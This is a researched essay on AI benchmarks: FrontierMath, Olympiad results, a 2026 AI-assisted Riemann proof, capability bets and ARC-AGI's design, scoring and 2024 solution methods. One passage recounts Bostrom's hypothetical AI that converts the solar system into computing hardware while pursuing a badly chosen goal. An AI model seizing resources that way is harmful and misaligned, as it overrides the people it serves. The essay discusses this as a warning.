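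Part of the early rise in scores on such an exam can come from how the organizers choose the questions. They accepted a question for Humanity's Last Exam only if leading models of the day failed it. Suppose a model can answer 300 of 1,000 candidate questions. The organizers discard those 300, and the model scores zero on the rest. A second model can also answer 300, but only 150 are the same. It scores 150 out of 700, or 21 percent, without being any better than the first. The exam's answer key is also flawed. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicts about 29 percent of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions.

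### FrontierMath and the Olympiad

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of new problems developed with more than 70 mathematicians. One published sample requires finding a particular polynomial of degree 19 and computing its value at 19, a 25-digit whole number. A computer can check such an answer instantly, and nobody can guess it. Fields Medalist Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to resist AI for at least several years. Models initially solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems.

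A month later OpenAI announced a score of about 25 percent for its new model o3. *Thinking Machines* (2025) calls that result "somewhat controversial", because it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions. Epoch AI had kept back 50 problems for independent testing, and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the others. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the best model in Epoch AI's own tests as of September 2025 was GPT-5, at 24.83 percent.

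In 2025 Epoch AI added an "extreme" tier of 50 problems, each designed as a short research project, and suggested that some might remain unsolved by AI "for decades". Within a year a system of cooperating AI agents had solved 23 of the 48 unpublished problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes the test, in which Epoch AI entered the problems itself so that the developers never saw them. Unlike most earlier entrants, the system had no limit on computation, so the scores are not quite comparable. The 25 problems it did not solve could still include one that lasts for decades.

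The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for the world's best school students, requires written proofs instead of final answers. Around the end of 2021, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the probability that an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano said 8 percent and Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. They were using the Olympiad to settle a disagreement about how abruptly AI would improve, and neither treated a gold medal as proof of general intelligence. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems missed gold by one point. A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold.

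People building such systems had made closer predictions. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* quotes a podcast in which Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, who founded the mathematical AI company Harmonic, guessed 2024 or 2025 for an Olympiad win. They also thought that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2029.

### The open problems of 2026

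Epoch AI has since started a separate benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, that consists entirely of unsolved research questions. Unlike an exam, it is not limited to questions that somebody has already answered, and a model cannot have memorized the solutions because none exist yet.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 a model at OpenAI disproved the conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

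The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July, when Anthropic's model Fable helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

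Expectations for the hardest problems stayed modest. That summer, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which failed but produced an advance on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than a week earlier.

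Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s*. Under the hypothesis, every zero of this function lies on a single line, where the real part of *s* is 1/2, apart from some easily found zeros at negative even numbers. This would limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for that count is off by at most about 1.1 million.

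On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that he had set the direction but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning. Alpöge did not publish the version in ordinary language, which runs to about 60,000 pages according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of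 the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). He later called his original figure of 250,000 pages a joke.

Almost nobody had expected this in 2026. Tao had recently suggested 2050. Professional-level forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035. Even the optimistic prediction that Tenev and Achim made in 2024 was three years too late.

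Some people had also said beforehand what such a proof would mean. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told a Scientific American reporter that an AI that could prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reprints the remark, and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) dates it to 2024. Yudkowsky wrote after the announcement that people had long named Riemann as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) notes that Yudkowsky himself had done so in advance. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is a weaker precedent. Bostrom imagines an AI that is told to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware. He uses the story to warn about badly chosen goals and doesn't estimate how intelligent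 the prover would have to be.

None of this is a clear claim that passing a test would be enough to show superintelligence. A canary warns of a danger before it arrives, and Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, well short of the 90 percent that a weapon needs. He reasoned that the methods should carry over to any task with a definite test of success, including making better AI.

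Williams thought this might be right but "could also be totally wrong", because the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, had raised a similar doubt on the Dwarkesh Podcast before the proof. A solution might depend on spotting a link between distant fields, as when the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised a formula about the zeros, and Sanderson thought this was quite different from what white-collar work requires. The doubt is reasonable for office work but has less force against Yudkowsky's main worry, because AI research consists largely of mathematics, programming and experiments with measurable results.

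Others suggested that the problem had been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, accepted this but replied that radically better AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. Snider saw the same event as good news, arguing that AI had become superhuman at research before it could act broadly in the world on its own, and that Claude had worked unsupervised for weeks without, as far as anyone knew, doing anything alarming. That last observation is weak evidence, since it rests mostly on the absence of bad news.

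Sutherland, who had not wanted to meet such an AI, compiled and checked the proof himself and put the chance of an error at "approximately zero". According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), he called it a victory for humans. By contrast, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember it as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken them in mathematics. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) collects many comments, including an objection from Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof does not answer. Within a week there was a new test. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recounts that a fellow researcher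 told him AI lacked real creativity because it had never *posed* a question as good as Riemann's.

### Tests still standing

One of the best-known tests outside mathematics, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house, find the machine, the coffee and a mug, and brew a cup. Almost any adult can do this, which makes it a fairer candidate for a necessity claim than a proof that no one had found since 1859. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, but said the robots still made frequent mistakes. Success in a few homes also does not show that a robot could make coffee in any home, as Wozniak's test requires.

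In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, publicly offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on a harder set of tasks. Marcus would lose if, by 2029, AI could do at least three of five things: follow a film, follow a novel, work as a competent cook in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet.

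Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepted a revised bet in December 2024. It lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The revised list drops the kitchen task. The new tasks include writing legal briefs without invented cases, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and producing Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries.

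The bet has a year to run, and the Riemann proof bears on at least three of its tasks. Claude and Alpöge formalized an enormous argument in Lean, which is strong evidence on the item about proofs, although the bet asks for "arbitrary" proofs from the literature, which is a wider demand. The 17 million lines are also code that a computer has checked for errors, but a theorem is a much more exact specification than a non-expert's description of an app. The bet requires Nobel-caliber discoveries to be made with "little or no human involvement", and Alpöge was involved in the proof. Other items depend on taste, such as whether a film's script deserved an Oscar, so the bet may end in an argument even if nobody disputes what the models can do.

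Tests like these get less attention than the ones that machines have passed, and this distorts the overall picture. When a machine passes a famous test, newspapers report it and people look up who had said that it could never happen. There is no corresponding news on a day when a robot fails to make coffee. Suppose that people have proposed 200 tests and machines have passed 80. Suppose also that people remember 60 of the passed tests but only 6 of the other 120. Machines have then passed 91 percent of the tests that anyone remembers, and 40 percent of all of them. (The numbers are invented, since nobody has a full list.)

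A refuted claim, such as the one about chess, is still refuted despite this selection bias. But the bias undermines the forecast that the next test will be beaten because all the others were. A list fixed in advance, such as the ten tasks in the bet, is better evidence for such a forecast because it still includes any tasks that AI systems failed.

People can also misremember an unsolved test problem as one that has since been solved. When Häggström began writing about the Riemann proof, he thought a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander had used the hypothesis to illustrate what a vastly scaled-up language model might do. He checked and found that Alexander's example was P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. That problem was still open in late November 2026, though bettors had just raised the chance of a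 resolution before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50.

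## How are the ARC-AGI puzzles defined and scored?

In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published a collection of colored grid puzzles that require almost no knowledge, unlike exams for language models, which were made harder mostly by requiring more of it. He named the collection the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It was later renamed ARC-AGI because other AI benchmarks had similar names, and the 2019 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a competition with more than a million dollars in prizes for solving them.

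### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task they know in advance without making it more intelligent. One way is to build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program will solve that puzzle, but only the engineer needed intelligence to solve it.

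The other way is to add training data. Chollet describes a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, it repeats the action stored with the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play the game extremely well and still be useless at anything else. He cites OpenAI Five as a real example. It beat top human players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

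Skill is decent evidence of intelligence in people. Someone who plays chess well, for example, must have learned it and probably could have learned many other things instead. Chollet concluded that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence in a machine unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. By that standard, success at chess, Go or any exam isn't enough to show that a machine is intelligent, though success at a test of learning could be.

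This reasoning led to his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)].

The average covers a chosen range of tasks, called the *scope*, and "value" is how much each task matters to whoever is measuring. Chollet thinks all intelligence has a limited scope, including human intelligence. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a very simple algorithm at finding the longest route. He proposes comparing machines with people on tasks that people can learn.

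The other terms depend on the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task. *Priors* are the share of that program that the system effectively has before it starts learning. *Experience* is the share it could work out from new, relevant information during training, so repeating what it already knows adds nothing. *Generalization difficulty* is the share still missing after combining the initial system with the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If that simplest program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero, because the test requires nothing new.

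Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems learn the task equally well, both start with 200 bits of relevant prior knowledge, and the generalization difficulty is 0.6 for both. One needs 200 bits of experience and the other needs 600. The formula uses these amounts as fractions of the solution's length. Leaving out value and skill, which are equal, the faster learner scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5 and the slower one scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75. By this measure, the slower learner is half as intelligent as the faster one, even though they have the same skill.

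Nobody can do this calculation for a real system. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no program can, in general, compute the length of the shortest program, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin. The result also depends on the programming language. If the missing part of a solution is 1 bit long and the whole is 100, the generalization difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Gurevich still liked the informal definition and did not think it needed the mathematics. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom he consulted, was more doubtful and asked what real phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

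A system's ARC-AGI score is the percentage of tasks it solves and is not calculated with the formula. Chollet instead tried to control for priors and experience by assuming only knowledge that young children have and giving every test-taker the same few examples. He acknowledged that he had no measure of the tasks' generalization difficulty.

Another problem is that the score doesn't account for how much a system practiced beforehand. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet complained that one of the best systems had trained on millions of generated puzzles, while a child attempts the puzzles with no practice. If the two got the same score, they would rank equally on the benchmark, even though the child would be far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

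### From examples to an answer

Each puzzle, which Chollet calls a task, begins with a few pairs of grids, usually three. The same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The test-taker then sees one new input grid, or occasionally two or three, and has to work out the size and contents of each output grid. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colors.

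ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a tiny task, with numbers standing for colors and 0 for the background:

```
Example 1       Example 2       Example 3       Test
1 0  →  1 1     0 0  →  4 4     0 0  →  6 6     0 0  →  ? ?
0 0     1 1     4 0     4 4     6 0     6 6     0 8     ? ?
```

In each example, one cell has a color and the output is a grid filled with that color. The cell's position doesn't matter, since it is at the top in the first example and at the bottom in the others. The answer is therefore a 2 by 2 grid of 8s. The examples never show an 8, so a program that only memorized their outputs would fail.

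Other rules fit the examples too. "Fill the grid with the color in the left column that isn't background" works for all three, because the colored cell is always on the left, but it gives no answer for the test. "Fill the grid with the largest number" gives the right answer, although the numbers are only labels for colors and a person looking at the colors would never think of it. Scoring considers only the final grid, so it cannot distinguish this rule from the intended one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticizes most AI studies for reporting only accuracy and assuming that it reflects competence.

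Real tasks are much larger. The median grid in the collection is 9 cells high and 10 wide, and output grids in the public evaluation set have 235 cells on average. Every cell must be right, and a task with several test inputs counts as solved only if all the outputs are right. A solver that colored each cell correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get every cell in a 235-cell grid right only about 9 percent of the time. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input, to make up for slips and ambiguous puzzles, but ARC Prize allows two.

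The puzzles use no language, no facts about the world and no pictures of real things. Chollet based them on core knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology about basic notions that people have from birth or acquire very early. He lists four kinds:

- Objects. Neighboring cells, or cells of the same color, can form one thing, which continues to exist when another thing covers part of it. In one task a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch.
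- Goals. The input and output can look like the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding an efficient path around obstacles. Chollet thought this useful but perhaps not strictly necessary.
- Numbers. A task may require counting, sorting by size, or finding the most common shape. Quantities stay below about ten.
- Geometry. Tasks involve symmetry, rotation, scaling, lines, and being inside or outside something.

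Chollet admitted that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, and that his puzzles may not capture it properly.

### Public and hidden tasks

Chollet originally divided his 1,000 tasks into 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. ARC Prize introduced a semi-private set in mid-2024, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe the sets this way:

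| Set | Tasks | Who can see the tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Everyone | Learning the format and the core knowledge |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Everyone | Letting developers test their own systems |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100, harder | Companies whose models the organizers test | Testing commercial models |
| Private evaluation | 100, harder | Nobody outside the organizers | Official competition scores |

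The private set matters because Chollet wants to test whether a system can handle something that neither it nor its developers have prepared for. A developer could solve all 400 public evaluation tasks by hand, write a short program for each, and score 100 percent on them with a system that could not solve a single new puzzle. The public tasks and their solutions are also on the web, so models may have been trained on them. In the competition, entrants' programs attempt the private tasks without an internet connection. Commercial models usually run on their owners' computers, so the organizers have to send the tasks out. Those tasks could leak, so the organizers use the semi-private set instead.

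Entrants can learn about hidden tasks by submitting programs repeatedly. If an entrant changes a program and its score rises by one point, the change probably helped with a hidden task. By the end of 2024, competitors had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. With only 100 tasks, scores also vary by chance. A system that could solve 85 percent of all such puzzles would usually score between 78 and 92 on a random 100 of them.

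The organizers found a more serious weakness when they reviewed the first competition, held in 2020. No entry scored much above 20 percent, but together the entries solved 49 percent of the private tasks, all by some form of brute-force search through possible programs. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large part of the benchmark was too vulnerable to such methods to provide much evidence of progress towards AGI. Chollet had warned in 2019 that a thousand tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts.

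### How well people do

In 2019 Chollet wrote that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks without practice. His evidence was limited to three people with high IQs who had worked on the puzzles separately. Each task had been solved by at least one of them. Two people later took the private set and scored 97 and 98 percent, and together they solved every task. These tests show that people can solve the puzzles, but they provide little evidence of how well ordinary people would do.

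Johnson, Vong and colleagues at New York University ran the first proper study of human performance, *Fast and flexible* (2021). They gave 95 online workers ten tasks each from a pool of 40, with three attempts per task. The workers solved 83.8 percent of their tasks on average, but on the hardest task only 38.1 percent succeeded. All 40 tasks came from the easier training set, and the researchers left out tasks with several test inputs or large output grids.

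The same group's *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) then tested all 800 public tasks on 1,729 online workers. Most participants received five random tasks, so about ten people attempted each task.

| Attempts allowed | Training tasks, average score | Evaluation tasks, average score | Evaluation tasks that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 72.6% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
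| 3 | 76.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

About a quarter of the participants in the evaluation part left before finishing. The 64.2 percent average would have been 55.9 percent if they had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9 percent if they had solved them all. Pay may also have affected the average. Participants got $10 whether or not they were right, plus a $1 bonus if they solved one randomly chosen task and described the solution adequately. LeGris and colleagues stress that the average describes how paid internet workers do at that rate of pay and is not an absolute measure of human ability.

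The claim that people can solve nearly all the puzzles comes from the right-hand column of the table. It is true of people as a group, but this is a much easier standard than the one AI systems face. If each person has a 30 percent chance of solving a task and ten people try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. A task that most people fail can therefore count as solvable by humans. An AI system's score is more comparable with the human averages, or with the scores of the two people who took the private set.

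### Where the 85 percent target came from

ARC Prize offered a $600,000 grand prize for a score of 85 percent on the private set. At launch, the organizers described 85 percent as the average human score on the public evaluation tasks. Chollet told Patel that average humans had "scored about 85" and that any smart person should reach 90 to 95.

ARC Prize (2024) corrected the claim on its website about a day later, after a reader objected, and acknowledged that published studies had tested people only on the easier training tasks. The 85 percent target is very close to the 83.8 percent that Johnson and colleagues had found on their 40 training tasks. The organizers said they had also considered targets of 95 to 100 percent and called their choice "somewhat arbitrary". They chose 85 percent because of the existing research, and because it was high enough to count as solving the benchmark but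 left room for flaws in the puzzles.

The larger New York University study came out less than three months later. With two attempts, as in the competition, its participants averaged 60.2 percent on the public evaluation tasks. The 85 percent target was therefore about 25 points above the average online worker and 12 or 13 below the two people who had taken the private set, though these comparisons are rough because Chollet and colleagues suspect that the evaluation sets are not equally hard for people. The target was never a measured human average on the tasks that decided the prize.

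### What a solution would mean

In 2019, Chollet wrote that a program that solved ARC at a human level "would represent the ability to program an AI from demonstrations alone". A user could show it a handful of examples of a complex task, and it would do the task. He expected it to handle a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He thought it would also be useful in roughly the same areas as a human mind, since it would start from the same core knowledge as people.

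This is close to a sufficiency claim, but Chollet immediately called his claims "highly speculative" and said they might be completely wrong, especially if the puzzles allowed unintelligent shortcuts. He compared them to Allen Newell's past hopes for chess. As evidence, he noted that people who do well on IQ tests, which resemble ARC, tend to do well at other cognitive tasks. By his own reasoning about chess, that is weak evidence about machines. He also said one of ARC's weaknesses was that nobody had shown its scores predict performance at anything else.

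The prize's publicity in 2024 was much less cautious about what the puzzles measure. ARC Prize (2024) announced the competition by calling ARC-AGI "the only AI eval which measures general intelligence" and describing it as "easy for humans and impossible for modern AI". By that autumn, ARC Prize was calling it "the only formal benchmark of AGI" on its home page. ARC Prize was treating Chollet's definition of intelligence as settled, although he had written in 2019 that many definitions could be valid and that he did not claim to have found the one true one.

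The day after the launch, ARC Prize said that beating the benchmark was "necessary, but not sufficient" for AGI. It compared a solution to the invention of the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, which researchers still had to develop and scale up. But it also said that a solution would, at a minimum, fix the unreliability that keeps people from trusting AI products. Chollet had made no such claim in his paper, and it doesn't follow from the design of the test, because a system could fill in every grid correctly and still invent a legal case.

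The organizers wrote that "Any AGI will necessarily beat ARC-AGI", and beating it meant scoring 85 percent. But in the larger New York University study, only about a third of participants solved all the evaluation tasks they tried, and a sixth solved none. Most of these people would presumably not have reached 85 percent under the same conditions, even though humans are the standard example of general intelligence. The organizers could fairly reply that the participants had little reason to try hard, and that a machine doesn't get bored. But the claim then needs a condition about effort, and perhaps a lower threshold.

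ARC Prize's *3 month update* argued that the failure of all known methods on the puzzles was evidence for Chollet's definition of AGI. The failure was good evidence that AI systems of the time lacked something most people have, but much weaker evidence that the missing thing was general intelligence, because a machine can fail a puzzle for many other reasons.

### Is it only one kind of puzzle?

One such reason, which Patel put to Chollet in the 2024 interview, could be that the puzzles are visual. People see colored shapes, with eyes and brains that evolved to pick out objects, while a language model receives a long string of digits. A person given the same digits would struggle too. On this view, a low score might mainly reflect poor vision, and models trained on more images would soon do better without being more intelligent.

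Chollet answered that the grids are small and use only ten symbols, so they are easy to write out as a sequence, the kind of input language models handle best. He also cited an experiment in which a language model trained further on some ARC tasks did well on small variations of them. In his view, this shows that the model can read the grids and carry out the rules, and that its difficulty is finding a new rule for an unfamiliar task.

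The experiment rules out the simplest version of the objection, that models cannot interpret the grids at all. It is less convincing against a subtler version, that training on a task might teach a model to pick out the shapes that matter in that task but not in a new one. A better test would keep the rules but change the form, for instance by describing the objects in words, and check whether the same puzzles remained hard.

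A broader criticism, which ARC Prize listed among the most common at its launch, is that AI systems have beaten many toy problems, such as poker and Go, with methods that did not carry over to anything useful. Chollet answers that those systems could practice their game in advance, while every ARC task follows a different rule. But all the tasks consist of small colored grids, and a developer can train a system on that format by generating millions of similar tasks. Chollet conceded to Patel that the benchmark might have flaws and that "maybe it could be hacked in that way."

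## How did AI systems pass the 85% mark on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024?

In December 2024, an unreleased version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, becoming the first system to pass the 85 percent target. No other system had passed 56 percent on either of the hidden sets. Progress to that level had taken more than four years, and language models contributed almost nothing for most of that time.

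### Program search, 2020 to 2023

The first public contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with $20,000 in prizes. The winner, known as icecuber, solved about 20 percent of the private set with brute-force program search. This method needs a small programming language made for the puzzles, in which each command changes a grid in one way, such as rotating it, cropping it to its largest object or filling a shape with a color. The software tries every command, then every sequence of two, and so on, and keeps those that turn every example input into the right output.

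Such a search quickly becomes too large. With 100 commands there are 10,000 sequences of two, 100 million of four and 10^16 of eight, so the software finds only short rules. But neural networks did far worse. According to Chollet and colleagues, no deep-learning entry in 2020 scored above 1 percent, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation tasks.

Two more contests followed in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. Entrants made the search more efficient by designing better puzzle languages, but by early 2024 the record on the private set was only about 33 percent. A team called MindsAI held that record with a language model trained a little further on each puzzle.

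### The 2024 competition

ARC Prize declared that "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed" when it launched its competition on June 11, 2024. Its founders, Chollet and Knoop, argued that language models memorize patterns of reasoning and apply them to similar cases, but cannot produce new reasoning for unfamiliar ones. They said that more scale would not change this and that AI needed new architectures or algorithms that could learn during the test. They also complained that the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods and that language models had drawn researchers away from other work. In Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*, Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years".

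The grand prize for reaching 85 percent on the private set was initially $500,000 and rose to $600,000 in September. An entrant's program had 12 hours to attempt the 100 private tasks, or about seven minutes each, on a single older graphics processor. It had no internet access, so it could not use a commercial model such as GPT-4o. Winners had to publish their code.

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* defended the main contest's limit on computation by arguing that anyone with a data center could solve the puzzles by brute force, and that efficiency is an important part of general intelligence. But many people wanted to know how the best commercial models would do, so ARC Prize opened a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, with no prize money. Entrants could use the internet and spend up to $10,000 on a run, about a thousand times the value of the computation allowed in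 the main contest. They were scored on the 400 public evaluation tasks, and the organizers checked the results on the 100 semi-private tasks.

When the organizers reran icecuber's 2020 program, it solved 39 percent of the public evaluation tasks but only 17 percent of the semi-private ones. An ARC-AGI-1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set it comes from.

### Writing programs with a language model

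Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, started work on the puzzles after a colleague suggested that language models could surely beat the record. Six days of work produced the method that Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a puzzle as an image and in several text forms, including a list of the cells that each colored shape occupies. It also receives worked examples of how to reason about other puzzles.
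2. It reasons about the rule and writes a Python program to carry it out. It does this about 5,000 times for each puzzle.
3. Greenblatt's software runs the programs on the puzzle's examples and picks the 12 most promising. GPT-4o sees what each of these produced and writes about 3,000 corrected versions in all.
4. The software takes the programs that get every example right, runs them on the test input, and submits the three most common answers.

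GPT-4o doesn't have to be reliable for this to work, because each program can be checked against the examples. If only one program in 1,000 is correct, a batch of 8,000 will almost certainly contain at least one correct one, and usually several. Some wrong programs will also fit the three examples by luck, but their outputs on the test are less likely to match each other, so the vote removes many of them.

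Greenblatt's system solved 50 percent of 100 randomly chosen public evaluation tasks, or 48 percent with two attempts instead of three. A smaller version that wrote 2,048 programs per task scored 42 percent on the full public evaluation set and 43 percent on the semi-private set. GPT-4o alone scored 9 percent on the public set and 5 percent on the semi-private set.

The corrections in the third step helped more than Greenblatt had expected. About 5,000 programs without corrections solved 37 percent of his 100 tasks, and the corrections raised this to 50 percent. He estimated that reaching 50 percent by sampling alone would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with his best instructions.

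He also found that each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, before corrections. With corrections, he calculated that reaching 70 percent would take about two million programs per puzzle if the trend held, a gain of 20 points from eight more doublings. At the same rate, 85 percent would take another six doublings, or about 134 million programs. Chollet and colleagues reached a similar figure, 100 million, and thought the computation for 100 tasks would cost several million dollars. By this estimate, a model that existed in the summer of 2024 could already have reached 85 percent if someone had paid for that much computation.

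Greenblatt thought his result contradicted Chollet's view that a language model learns nothing while it answers. He argued that at least one of these claims must be false:

- Solving half the puzzles requires at least a little learning about each one.
- Picking the best of several thousand programs is not itself learning.
- Language models never learn from what is in front of them.

Greenblatt rejected Chollet's last claim. Several thousand random Python programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must have learned something from the examples to get close. This is a good argument against the absolute form of Chollet's claim, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o learned much. Greenblatt called its learning far less competent than a person's, and he had supplied the search procedure and the worked examples.

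Greenblatt also attributed some of the failures to poor vision. GPT-4o could not read the colors from an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12, and it made mistakes on smaller ones. This supports Patel's objection to Chollet that the puzzles partly test vision, at least for a model working from images. Greenblatt expected ARC-AGI to become "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale".

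### Evolving the programs

Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, made the correction step the main part of the method. He calls the approach "evolutionary test-time compute" in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, after algorithms that imitate natural selection. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a first generation of Python programs. The software ranks them by how many example grids they get exactly right, then by how many cells they get right in the others. It shows Claude the best programs and their mistakes, and Claude writes the next generation. After up to four generations and 500 programs, the two best programs produce the two answers.

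Keeping only the top programs can leave the search stuck. Berman gives the case of 30 programs that solve the first two examples of a puzzle and a single program that solves only the third. If the software keeps the ten best, it discards the only program that solves the third example. Some of his prompts therefore combined several programs so that each example was solved by at least one of them, if any program had solved it.

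Berman tested whether generations helped by comparing them with a single large batch on 60 training tasks, using 200 calls to Claude per task with each method. The single batch solved 42 tasks, and four generations of 50 calls solved 45. A difference of three tasks could easily be luck, but 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations.

The full system scored 53.6 percent on the semi-private set and 58.5 percent on the public evaluation set. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Claude without the evolutionary software scored 14 percent on the semi-private set, so most of the gain came from generating many candidates and checking them. Berman doubted that the method would carry over to problems without such a check. A program can compare a grid with a known answer, but there is no equally simple test for whether an argument is sound.

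### Test-time training

The leading teams in the main contest could not use GPT-4o or Claude. They used much smaller models and changed the models' weights for every puzzle.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. In test-time training, the software makes a fresh copy of the original model for each puzzle and trains the copy on that puzzle's examples. Three examples are too few to train on, so the software makes many variants, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping the colors. It may also hide the output of one example and train the model to predict it from the others. The trained copy then predicts the test grid directly, without writing a program.

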